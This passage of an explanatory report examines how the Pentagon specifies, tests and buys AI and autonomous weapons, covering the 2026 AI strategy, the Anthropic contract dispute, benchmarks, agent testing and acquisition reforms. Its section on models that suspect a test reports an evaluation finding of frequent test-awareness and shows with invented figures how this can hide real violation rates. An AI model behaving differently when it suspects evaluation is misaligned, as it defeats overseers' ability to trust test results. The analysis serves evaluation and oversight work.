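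The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. Countries will decide only after the drafting whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. An internationally agreed description of autonomous weapons covers the radar-hunting munition, but until then each country that builds one decides for itself how to test it.

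## How are general-purpose AI models specified and tested for military use?

A radar-hunting munition is designed for one task, so testers know what to measure. A general-purpose AI model can translate a letter, write software or summarize an intelligence report, because companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train these models on huge amounts of text and other data. Armed forces often buy access to a model before deciding how to use it, so they may have no requirement to test it against when they buy it.

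American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into work across the department. Officials had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects, and had approved Claude for sensitive unclassified data. These checks show whether information is safe with a supplier, but not how often its model misreads a report or overlooks an enemy unit.

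Developers test their models too, but they choose the tests with all their customers in mind. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The safeguards had worked as Anthropic intended for the general public, but the agency had different needs, so Anthropic worked with it to adapt the model.

The Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI did not cover such cases, because it excluded generative AI, the category that includes these models.

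### The January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, set out its AI plans in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth dated January 9. Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force and ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each due to hold its first demonstration within six months. One of them, GenAI.mil, would give leading commercial models to the department's three million military and civilian staff. Another, Agent Network, would develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". An agent is a model connected to tools and memory so it can carry out a series of steps by itself, and a kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it.

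The memorandum also lists what the department wants from models and their suppliers.

| Demand | Deadline | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Put the latest models into use within 30 days of public release | None for setting up the system | Speed of delivery |
| Put "any lawful use" terms in every contract for AI services | 180 days | Freedom from suppliers' restrictions |
| Set benchmarks for "model objectivity" | 90 days | Freedom from "ideological" tuning |
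| Measure how much people use AI systems and how they affect missions | None | Popularity and usefulness |

Hegseth made the 30-day target and the objectivity benchmarks primary criteria for buying models. Neither measures how well a model does a military task. The measure of mission effects might do so, depending on how officials define it. Strategies do not normally contain error rates or operating conditions, and the earlier roadmaps did not. A roadmap usually leads to a requirement before anyone buys the machine, but these models were already in use.

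In the memorandum's most disputed sentence, Hegseth told the department that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using AI with "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not always act as its developers and users intend. He gave no evidence for the comparison, which is more plausible for some uses than for others. A clumsy summary of a supply report does little harm, and a clerk who waits a year for a better tool loses a year of help. But a model that misunderstands an order during an attack can kill people. Applying one judgment to both tasks has the same weakness as assigning one autonomy level to a whole aircraft.

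Hegseth also ordered a budget review of exercises that don't "meaningfully incorporate" AI. Using AI in more exercises could reveal more faults, but organizers now have a financial reason to include AI whether or not it helps. The memorandum lists testing among possible "blockers" to faster use and sets up a board that can waive rules not required by law.

Testing is still possible under the 30-day target because a computer can run thousands of trials overnight, but checking the answers takes longer. The drone's threshold of 1 error in 1,000 required 2,995 trials without an error. An expert who spent ten minutes on each of that many answers would need about 500 hours, or a month's work for three people. Covering all sixty combinations of conditions would take nearly 190 people a month, and a new model might arrive soon afterward.

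In autumn 2026 American officials began to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Axios used the phrase in a September headline, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, and by November Voice of America had shortened it to "SI" in a headline about military decisions. The term usually means AI that outperforms people at almost everything. It does not specify a task, conditions or an acceptable error rate to test against. No resulting change to a military requirement is publicly known.

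### Anthropic and fully autonomous weapons

The demand for "any lawful use" led to a public dispute over what a general model is fit to do. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited, among other things, mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Under Secretary Emil Michael for three months.

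In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the best AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defense and did not oppose them in principle. He said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer to work together to make the models more reliable.

The Pentagon's case was mainly about authority. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche of the Justice Department later wrote that the military needs "full access" to any model in its sensitive systems and that operational control does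 not belong to a technology company. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, which would make the dispute one about hypothetical uses.

Anthropic's restriction resembled the line "not for use in towns" in a weapon's manual. But an army writes its own manual and a commander can overrule it, while a contract gives the supplier some control over the limit. The Pentagon's objection was reasonable, because a government answers for its wars and a supplier could be too cautious or change its terms in a crisis. Anthropic argued that it understood the model's "edge cases, and failure modes" better than its customer did. Neither side published a trial of Claude choosing targets that reported the types of target, the conditions and the number of errors,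 so outsiders cannot judge how far from reliable it was. Even without the restriction, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would call for realistic tests of any weapon built around the model.

The restriction was also hard to enforce. The military version, Claude Gov, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or how the Pentagon uses the model. The company therefore depends on the Pentagon to report errors and violations.

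After Anthropic refused the new terms, Hegseth designated it a "supply chain risk", and the company sued in two courts under different laws. On August 27, 2026, a California court ruled against the government, finding that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The court also noted that officials had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on September 25 an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government under a 2018 law on procurement security.

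At the appeals court hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both later ruled for the government. Their concern is close to Anthropic's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons, and it applies equally to the models that would replace Claude.

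A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban in early September, before the appeals court ruled and despite signs of disagreement within the administration (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). The department was also introducing models tuned for military users (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it. The dispute remained unresolved going into December, with the exclusion upheld under one law and a designation struck down under another.

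The change of supplier has a safety drawback that neither court had to consider. Staff who had used Claude since 2024 had presumably learned some of the mistakes it tends to make, and another model will make different ones, even if it makes fewer.

### Why a benchmark score is not enough

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that general benchmarks cannot show that a model is safe for a military use. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. They compare military AI with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design under specific requirements; no regulator certifies a "generic" vehicle as safe for road, sea and air.

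In safety engineering, people decide how much risk they will tolerate in a given use, and engineers then gather evidence that the system stays below that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West cite safety integrity levels as an example, which set limits on how often a safety function may fail when it is needed.

| Safety integrity level | Maximum failure rate | Trials needed without a failure, at 95% confidence |
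|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 29,956 |

A model that correctly answers all 500 questions on a benchmark would have enough successes for level 2 but not level 3. That result counts only if the questions are a fair sample of the work. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that general models do worse in languages other than English, particularly Arabic, and that Israeli forces have used them to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza. Testers could not have detected errors in Arabic from an excellent score in English.

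They make a similar criticism of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful answers and the developer then adjusts its safeguards. This can find serious faults, but it does not show how often a fault will occur in a particular headquarters or how much damage it will do there.

The central argument is strong, because it also explains why a drone tested on tanks may be dangerous among harvesters. Some of the supporting claims are weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West wrote that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, which is hard to reconcile with the 94% that models reached on the difficult FrontierMath problems by September 2026. Yet that score does not measure how often a model mistranslates a noisy phone call. General benchmarks can also eliminate unsuitable models cheaply before anyone pays for a specific test, a use that the two researchers play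 down.

They also reject average human performance as a standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Those differences matter, but an officer choosing between a model and an exhausted translator still needs to compare them. A good comparison would count each one's dangerous mistakes as well as its total mistakes.

Khlaaf and Myers West want elected governments to decide, through public debate, how much risk is acceptable. They feared that AI companies would set lax limits. In the dispute over Claude, Anthropic wanted the stricter limit on autonomous weapons, but this gave the public no more say in the outcome.

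### What AI agents do to a test plan

The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. Its agents are supposed to search intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The announcement promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026). To find out whether existing methods could support that promise, the researchers collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO. They also interviewed a dozen specialists and worked out what each practice assumes. They identified eight assumptions that hold less well for agents.

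| What testers assume | How an agent can undermine it |
|---|---|
| They can divide its behavior into types and test a sample of each | Actions that look alike can have very different consequences |
| They know what information it will receive | It chooses its own sources while working |
| They know which systems it connects to | It can gain new tools or helper agents after approval |
| Repeated trials show a stable pattern | A small early variation can change every later step |
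| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | Its memory changes its behavior without a software update |
| Its goal stays the same | It can reinterpret the goal as events change |
| Tests of the parts say much about the whole | Agents can each be right and still contradict one another |
| A person can supervise it | It may work faster than anyone can check |

Richard and colleagues illustrate the sampling problem with an agent that recommends where to send units. It might recommend moving a maintenance team between support areas or, an hour before an attack, moving the troops who screen the main force. A test plan could treat both as "unit reassigned" and include only the harmless one. The number of possible sequences also grows quickly. An agent that chooses among five tools at each of ten steps has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible paths, even before counting differences in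 the information it receives along the way.

Long tasks make small error rates matter more. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, and never corrects itself, it completes 50 steps without a mistake with probability

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

Agents can detect and correct some of their errors, but an early misunderstanding can corrupt many later steps. Because the steps are far from independent, testers have to run whole tasks many times instead of multiplying the scores for single steps.

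An agent with memory can change its behavior after testing without any change to its code, so ordinary version control does not detect the difference. Suppose an agent keeps a continuous record of ships at sea and passes it from one watch to the next, along with its own guesses. The new officer may not be able to tell a guess from a radar contact, and after a month the agent may behave differently from the way it did when it passed the test. Engineers could clear the memory every day, but that would erase the continuous record the agent was meant to provide.

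Tests of single agents can miss faults that appear when several work together. For example, separate agents may plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance using different assumptions about where friendly forces will be. Each plan could pass its own test even though the army could not carry out all of them together. Measuring the whole group is also difficult, and Richard and colleagues cite a study of ten recent methods for coordinating agents in which seven reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs.

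A human supervisor is supposed to catch errors that testing misses, but needs time to do so. If an agent makes a recommendation every 20 seconds and a proper check takes two minutes, one officer can check only 30 of the 180 recommendations that arrive in an hour. A high approval rate is hard to interpret, because it could mean the agent is excellent or the officer has stopped reading the recommendations. Richard and colleagues suggest recording which recommendations people reject and why.

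These problems were inferred from documents, without testing an agent, and classified programs may already have solved some of them. Human staffs also choose their own sources, remember old guesses and misread a commander's intent, and armies manage this through training, rank and experience. An agent differs partly because every headquarters could run the same model and make the same mistake on the same day, and because the model could be replaced before anyone had learned how it behaves.

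Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can still support narrower claims. For example, an army might approve an agent to search twelve named databases and draft plans, with software that blocks it from sending orders. Testers could then check the agent's steps as well as its final answer, measure how much its results vary, and set an expiry date for the evidence. Some of the evidence would have to come from monitoring the agent in service, so the army would have to keep reviewing its approval.

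### Models that suspect a test

All these methods depend on a model behaving in a test much as it will in use, which is less certain if the model suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported on its test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

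Some invented figures show how this could mislead a buyer. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 0.1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 5% when it does not. If it suspects a test 96% of the time during trials, testers will see a violation rate of

(0.96 × 0.1%) + (0.04 × 5%) ≈ 0.3%

If it suspects a test in only 5% of real tasks, the rate in use will be about 4.8%, or 16 times as high.

The institute's figure comes from a non-military test and does not show that suspicion changed the model's behavior. A model might also suspect a test during real work. But Aegis tests raised a similar concern, because crews could guess that a practice attack was coming when other aircraft left the area. One remedy is to copy the Navy's arrangement at Pearl Harbor in the 1980s, when an experimental system received the same data as the real headquarters but could not affect operations. A model in that position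 would have fewer clues that it was being tested, and officers could compare its advice with their actual decisions.

### When capabilities outrun requirements

The best argument for the January strategy is that written requirements now often lag behind the technology. An official who wrote a requirement for a language model in 2023 would probably have described what models could do that year and missed uses that became practical before the paperwork was finished. Forecasters have recently underestimated AI, so a buyer who insists on predicting every use may get an obsolete tool. Hegseth argued that the department cannot rely on models that are "months or years old".

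Users have also found uses for these models without waiting for a formal list. Amodei said the government was using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning, simulation and cyber operations, among other tasks. Anthropic told the California court that, apart from the argument over restrictions, it had received only positive feedback from government customers. The company had an interest in saying so, but Hegseth's praise supports the claim. Commanders found the Predator drone useful before it did well in any operational test, and the same may be true of a general-purpose model.

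In these cases the capability exists but the requirement is missing, the reverse of the problem with Future Combat Systems. A requirement still matters because a model that can do a task may not do it reliably enough for every purpose. Officers can use a translation model that gets one sentence in 50 wrong to sort captured documents for closer reading, but they should not rely on it alone to decide whether a caller said "weapons" or "tools".

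If the military wrote a requirement for each use, rather than for the model, it could field new models quickly and still test them. Each requirement might be a page long and list the task, the kinds of data, the most serious errors and the highest acceptable rate of each. Testers could keep a few thousand hidden cases for each use and run every new model on them within the 30 days. The experts would do most of their work once, when they wrote the correct answers, although they would have to replace cases as the war changed. This would work best where answers are easy to score, as in translation, and would be much harder for campaign plans, because two good officers may disagree about the answer.

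### AI and targeting errors in 2026

According to Fox News, the American military confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran and said that humans made the final decisions. The statement does not show which tools helped select which targets, or whether AI caused or prevented any particular mistaken strike. Knowing that a person approved a strike also does not explain why it was mistaken, because that person may have relied on a model's summary, an old map or a mistaken informant.

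The number of errors alone is a poor guide to whether AI makes targeting safer. Suppose a staff without AI attacks 50 targets a day and 2% of the attacks, or one a day, are mistakes. With AI, the staff attacks 500 targets a day and only 1%, or five a day, are mistakes. The error rate has halved, but there are five times as many mistaken attacks. The tool may have improved each decision while allowing commanders to order many more strikes.

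Israel's campaign in Gaza provides a better-documented example of a flawed assumption in a targeting tool. Khlaaf and Myers West cite 2024 reporting by *The Washington Post* on an algorithm that used cell tower data to estimate the number of civilians in an area. It did not account for phones that were off or out of power, or for children without phones. If a building held 25 adults with phones and 15 children without them, and a fifth of the phones were off, such a method would count 20 of the 40 people. The method could therefore underestimate the danger to civilians, but the example does not show how many deaths resulted, and it is not evidence about American tools in 2026.

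To find the cause of a mistaken strike, investigators would need the tool's input data, model version and exact output, and a record of what the officer checked and how long the check took. They would also need to know what the same staff would have done without the tool. For instance, if an old database listed a school as a barracks, a human analyst and an AI model could both have repeated the error.

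## Does faster buying with looser requirements make autonomous systems safer?

In 2025 and 2026, Hegseth ordered an end to the Pentagon's joint process for setting requirements, halved the staff of its independent test office, and gave officials new power to waive the department's rules. His main aim was speed. Reformers think such changes could also make weapons safer, because troops would try real machines early instead of waiting years for one that matches a forecast. Critics fear the department is losing the people who would notice if the machines were dangerous.

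"Looser requirements" can mean two things with opposite effects. Officials might drop an arbitrary demand, like the one for a fire extinguisher on the Army's 14 kg scouting robot. They might also stop specifying where a machine will operate and how often it may fail, and then nobody can test whether the machine is good enough.

### Trying machines earlier

According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), major weapon programs were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from 10 years in 2019. A requirement written 12 years before a war is largely a guess about the enemy. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) lists "overly prescriptive requirements" among the problems that slow programs down. *Required to Fail* attacks the joint process, which one of the report's coauthors called a "cathedral of paperwork" in Breaking Defense (2025), complaining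 that it separated needs from money.

Reformers want the Pentagon to work more like a technology company, which builds the simplest version of a product that customers would find useful, watches them use it, corrects it and repeats the process. In its December 2025 report, GAO compared the Pentagon's testing rules with four practices of such companies: involving testers from the start, testing in repeated rounds, using detailed digital models of the product, and asking users for feedback throughout. The rules for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but the rules for the two tracks that account for most weapon spending largely omitted them.

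The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. The Navy refused to require written agreements for regular user feedback, according to Military.com's *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*.

Some invented numbers show what short cycles can gain. Suppose a fault in a drone shows up in 2% of trials, and the army can afford 100 trials. The chance of finding the fault is

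1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

whether the army holds all the trials at the end or in five rounds of 20. But with five rounds, there is an 80% chance that the fault appears by the end of the fourth, which leaves at least 20 trials for checking the repair. If all the trials come in one block at the end, the engineers have none left.

The army gets this benefit without running more trials, but it has to leave time and money for repairs between rounds. Each repair also changes the drone, so some earlier results may no longer apply. If all 100 trials take place on a range without farm machinery, the army won't learn under either schedule that the drone attacks harvesters, though it might learn this from a trial with an ordinary unit in a farming district.

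### What replaced the joint requirements process?

Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ended the joint requirements process after 22 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The council of senior officers that used to approve requirements now ranks "Key Operational Problems" each year. A new office explains these problems to companies and runs experiments with possible solutions. A board led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs then recommends which solutions to fund from a special reserve, starting with the fiscal 2027 budget.

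Each service now sets its own requirements. The Department of Defense ordered this change in a memorandum that also gave the Joint Staff 15 days, with one round of comments, to deal with the few documents that still need joint approval. The department also told the services to allow for "buy-before-build" purchases and to remove reviews that add little value.

Starting with a problem, such as "ships take too long to find mines," leaves less room for imagined capabilities than starting with a particular machine, such as "a robot submarine that searches for 75 hours without a breakdown." But once a service has picked a solution, someone still has to describe where and how troops will use it.

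Some dangers also arise when one service's weapons operate near another's forces. In 2003, the Army's Patriot crews shot down a Navy jet and a British one. An army that writes its own requirements may be reluctant to pay for protecting other forces' aircraft. The new experiments could reveal such problems because the memorandum requires their organizers to consider whether different forces' equipment works together, though it does not mention safety or operational testing. There is no proof that joint approval would have helped prevent the Patriot accidents, since the old process began that same year.

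### A smaller test office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut from 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). That is a 51% cut. He also ended contractor support within seven days, although managers could ask to keep some contractors, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

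In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth justified cutting the office's staff by citing an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the reduction "dangerous" and warned that it put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

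A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. GAO did not report that the changes had allowed a dangerous weapon to reach troops. It may be too early to know, because a weapon whose test plan got less attention in 2026 might not be fielded for several years.

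The saving Hegseth expects is small compared with the cost of a single bad weapon. When Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York in 1985, the Army had spent about $1.8 billion of a planned $4.8 billion. The remaining $3 billion equals ten years of that saving, even before adjusting for inflation. The test office was not solely responsible for the cancellation, but its independent judgment mattered because the Army's own evaluation had been much more favorable.

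Cutting oversight may also save less time than officials hope. In its December 2025 report, GAO found that programs regularly start with unrealistic plans and that testing later exposes the faults, although program managers often blame the testing for delays. Reducing testing would not remove those faults. The audit did not assess Hegseth's November 2025 order to reduce test oversight further, because he issued it after GAO had sent its draft to the Pentagon.

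### The Barrier Removal Board

The January 2026 AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary for contractors, lists slow security approvals, contracting, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification" among the board's targets. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

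Some barriers deserve to be waived. If one headquarters has already checked a program's security, a second may gain nothing by repeating the whole check. But the department itself wrote many of the rules specific to AI and autonomous weapons, including its manual on testing AI and most of its directive on autonomy. The law requires operational tests of major weapons, but a small AI tool bought as a subscription may be covered only by department rules that the board can waive.

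The strategy also requires monthly figures on how fast the leading AI projects are progressing. A board that sees delays every month but dangers only after an accident will tend to favor speed. The department could correct for this by recording, for each waiver, the risk it creates, the official who accepted that risk and an expiry date. No waiver of a testing rule has become public.

### How Replicator fell short

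Replicator was an earlier attempt to buy autonomous systems quickly. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced it in August 2023 as a way to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. She wanted the military to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, all cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion over two years. To save time, it relied heavily on systems companies had already developed, such as the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that Ukraine had used in combat.

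Deliveries numbered in the hundreds by the August 2025 deadline, according to press reports. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that some systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to manufacture. Officials had also struggled to find software that could control large numbers of different drones together. This fits the record of the Pentagon's roadmaps, in which single machines with narrow jobs tended to arrive before swarms.

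Reuters described two accidents in Navy trials of drone boats in 2025. In one, a boat stalled off California and another ran into its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. In the other, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the crewed boat pulling it, throwing the captain into the sea. Rescuers reached him, and he declined medical treatment. Reuters attributed the accidents to human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other suppliers.

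Reformers can fairly say that these trials served their purpose by exposing faults before a war. The accidents also show why someone has to test the boat and its software together, since each can pass a separate test and the combination can still fail. Field trials of an immature machine can also endanger people nearby, as they did the captain of the towing boat.

Comparing Replicator's hundreds of systems in two years with the 12-year average overstates its speed. The average comes from major programs, including submarines and new aircraft, while many of Replicator's drones existed before it began. The goal was also only a number of machines, so a commander could have met it with 3,000 drones that failed half the time.

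### From Replicator to a new command

The Pentagon moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. In July 2026 Hegseth also created a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to senior leaders (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On September 30 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which he said would "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

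Hegseth argued that Ukraine succeeded because it could adapt, not because of any one type of drone. He wants operators to work directly with engineers and companies and to control more of the money. An operator who has watched a drone lose its radio link has good reason to spend money on fixing it. But Ukraine's units get their evidence from fighting an enemy, while a peacetime command gets it from trials that someone has to design.

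The project's leaders plan to begin operating the command by October 1, 2027. Under a November 30, 2026 memorandum described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), officials are to discuss the necessary powers with Congress by the end of December and send President Trump their choice of commander by January 7. If Congress does not act, they wrote, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

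They described the mission as building cheap unmanned forces quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. They did not mention safety or testing, but this proves little because a short mission statement leaves out a great deal. Who judges the drones is more important. If the commander responsible for fielding large numbers of them also decides whether they passed their tests, the command will have the same conflict of interest that the Army had with the Sergeant York.

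In the same speech, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare. Two of its three directors, Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, run or helped found companies that sell technology to the military. They know what engineers can build, but their companies could profit from the future they describe.

### Unfinished technology on the fast track

The Pentagon already had a faster route, the "middle tier" of acquisition, whose programs are supposed to finish within five years. Congress exempted these programs from the joint requirements process when it created the route in 2015, so their record gives a rough idea of what happens without that process.

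GAO reported in July 2026 that 18 of 40 programs (45%) entered the middle tier with immature technologies between 2018 and 2025. Nine programs started with several immature technologies and made limited progress in developing them. Some middle-tier programs were ending without producing anything troops could use. Removing the joint paperwork evidently did not stop officials from building plans around imagined capabilities. The comparison with slower routes is imperfect, because officials may choose the fast route for unusually new technology.

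GAO wants the Pentagon to require mature technologies at the start of a rapid program, or to develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed. Such a rule would guard against repeating Future Combat Systems, in which the Army designed light vehicles around a network that did not exist. But a promising technology may reach troops later if it has no weapon program to pay for it. The rule would also need to specify the conditions in which a technology has been shown to work.

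### Ten AI projects

In October 2026 GAO published an audit of "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its efforts to make AI safe and trustworthy. The department had 378 known uses of AI in February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The auditors asked ten services, agencies and commands about one use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

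| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Will someone continuously monitor the system's outputs in use? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Do any of its requirements match the Responsible AI principles? | 4 said none did |
| Have you set up, or begun to set up, an oversight body? | 9 yes |

An oversight body can do little about risks that nobody has identified, so the high number in the last row is less reassuring than it looks. But the sample has only ten cases, and even if GAO had drawn them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share from about 12% to 74%. GAO warned against applying the results to the whole department.

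The Responsible AI office, whose job was to help these projects, was also short of staff. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished in April (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). A council meant to share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during that gap they had run into problems that cooperation would have helped with (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Pentagon Responsible AI*).

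These gaps predate the new strategy. GAO carried out the survey between June and August 2025, months before Hegseth signed the strategy, and the council stopped meeting under the previous administration. But under the strategy, a weak system of checks must keep up with faster buying. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, though officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization.

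### Stating where a system may be used

A buyer can shorten a requirement considerably and still include a page on operating conditions. For the drone, that page might permit attacks only in open country, by day, in dry weather, after civilians have left. This would have kept the drone away from the harvesters even if nobody had thought of them, because a farming district at harvest time is not on the list. A list of forbidden places would have worked only if someone had predicted the danger.

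Writing the page takes perhaps a few days. The larger drawbacks are that commanders lose freedom and that an enemy who learns the limits can fight at night or in the rain. The army also needs a way to tell when conditions have changed, for example because refugees have returned to an area. It can widen the limits as testers collect more evidence, which suits short cycles.

Civilian regulators in California require companies that want to put driverless cars on public roads to state the roads, speeds and weather in which the cars can operate. A robotaxi company can refuse a trip in heavy fog, but a commander under attack may have to use a system outside its stated limits. The Patriot crews of 2003 had to stay on duty even though the sky was full of friendly aircraft, but they could still have learned from a written limit that the automatic mode was unsafe in those conditions.

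### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is good enough for a stated use. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose one for military AI in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. Several of them work in the Pentagon's AI office. The main claim in each case is that the system will do what its users intend within its "defined scope", without unacceptable risk, throughout its life. Developers break this into smaller claims and support each with evidence.

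One smaller claim might be that the drone does not attack civilian vehicles. If the only evidence is tests with four kinds of army truck, a reviewer can immediately see that none of them involved a civilian vehicle. An ordinary test report could describe the same tests as a complete success because the drone passed them all.

The method could also catch faults that lie between specialties. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot whose mechanical parts satisfy a safety board, while security experts check its software for familiar kinds of attack. Neither group checks whether a misleading pattern in front of the camera could make the robot swerve, but a single argument about the whole robot gives someone a reason to do so.

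All this takes skilled labor. If an assurance case took one specialist a hypothetical four weeks, covering the Pentagon's 378 known uses of AI would take about 33 years of one person's work. Officials could save effort by writing short cases for low-risk office tools. They would also need evidence from suppliers, but the Air Force told GAO that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms.

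The method has failed in Britain. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case prepared for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, and in 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and treated the work largely as paperwork. An assurance case therefore needs a reader who is independent of the program and has time to challenge it, and the test office has lost such people. Kapusta and colleagues have yet to supply templates and worked examples, so their version is still largely a proposal.

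### Testing manuals for AI

The Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI addresses a narrower failure by keeping some test data from developers so that they cannot train a model on it. Collecting that data can be expensive, and Kapusta and colleagues warn that testers may need more than anyone can feasibly gather. The rule is worth the cost for a weapon, because without it a high score may show very little about how the system would perform on new data.

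The manual has been in force since late 2024, but no public comparison shows whether programs that followed it had fewer failures. Its exclusion of generative models matters more now that so many staff can use them. Adding guidance on them to the manual would probably do more for safety than a more detailed chapter on image recognition.

Much of the other advice on AI is optional. GAO's audit of testing rules focused on formal policies because programs generally do not have to follow guidance. Even staff who want to use the guidance may not be able to. The Marine Corps told GAO that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where some of the most dangerous systems are likely to be.

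### Do the software buying rules cover AI?

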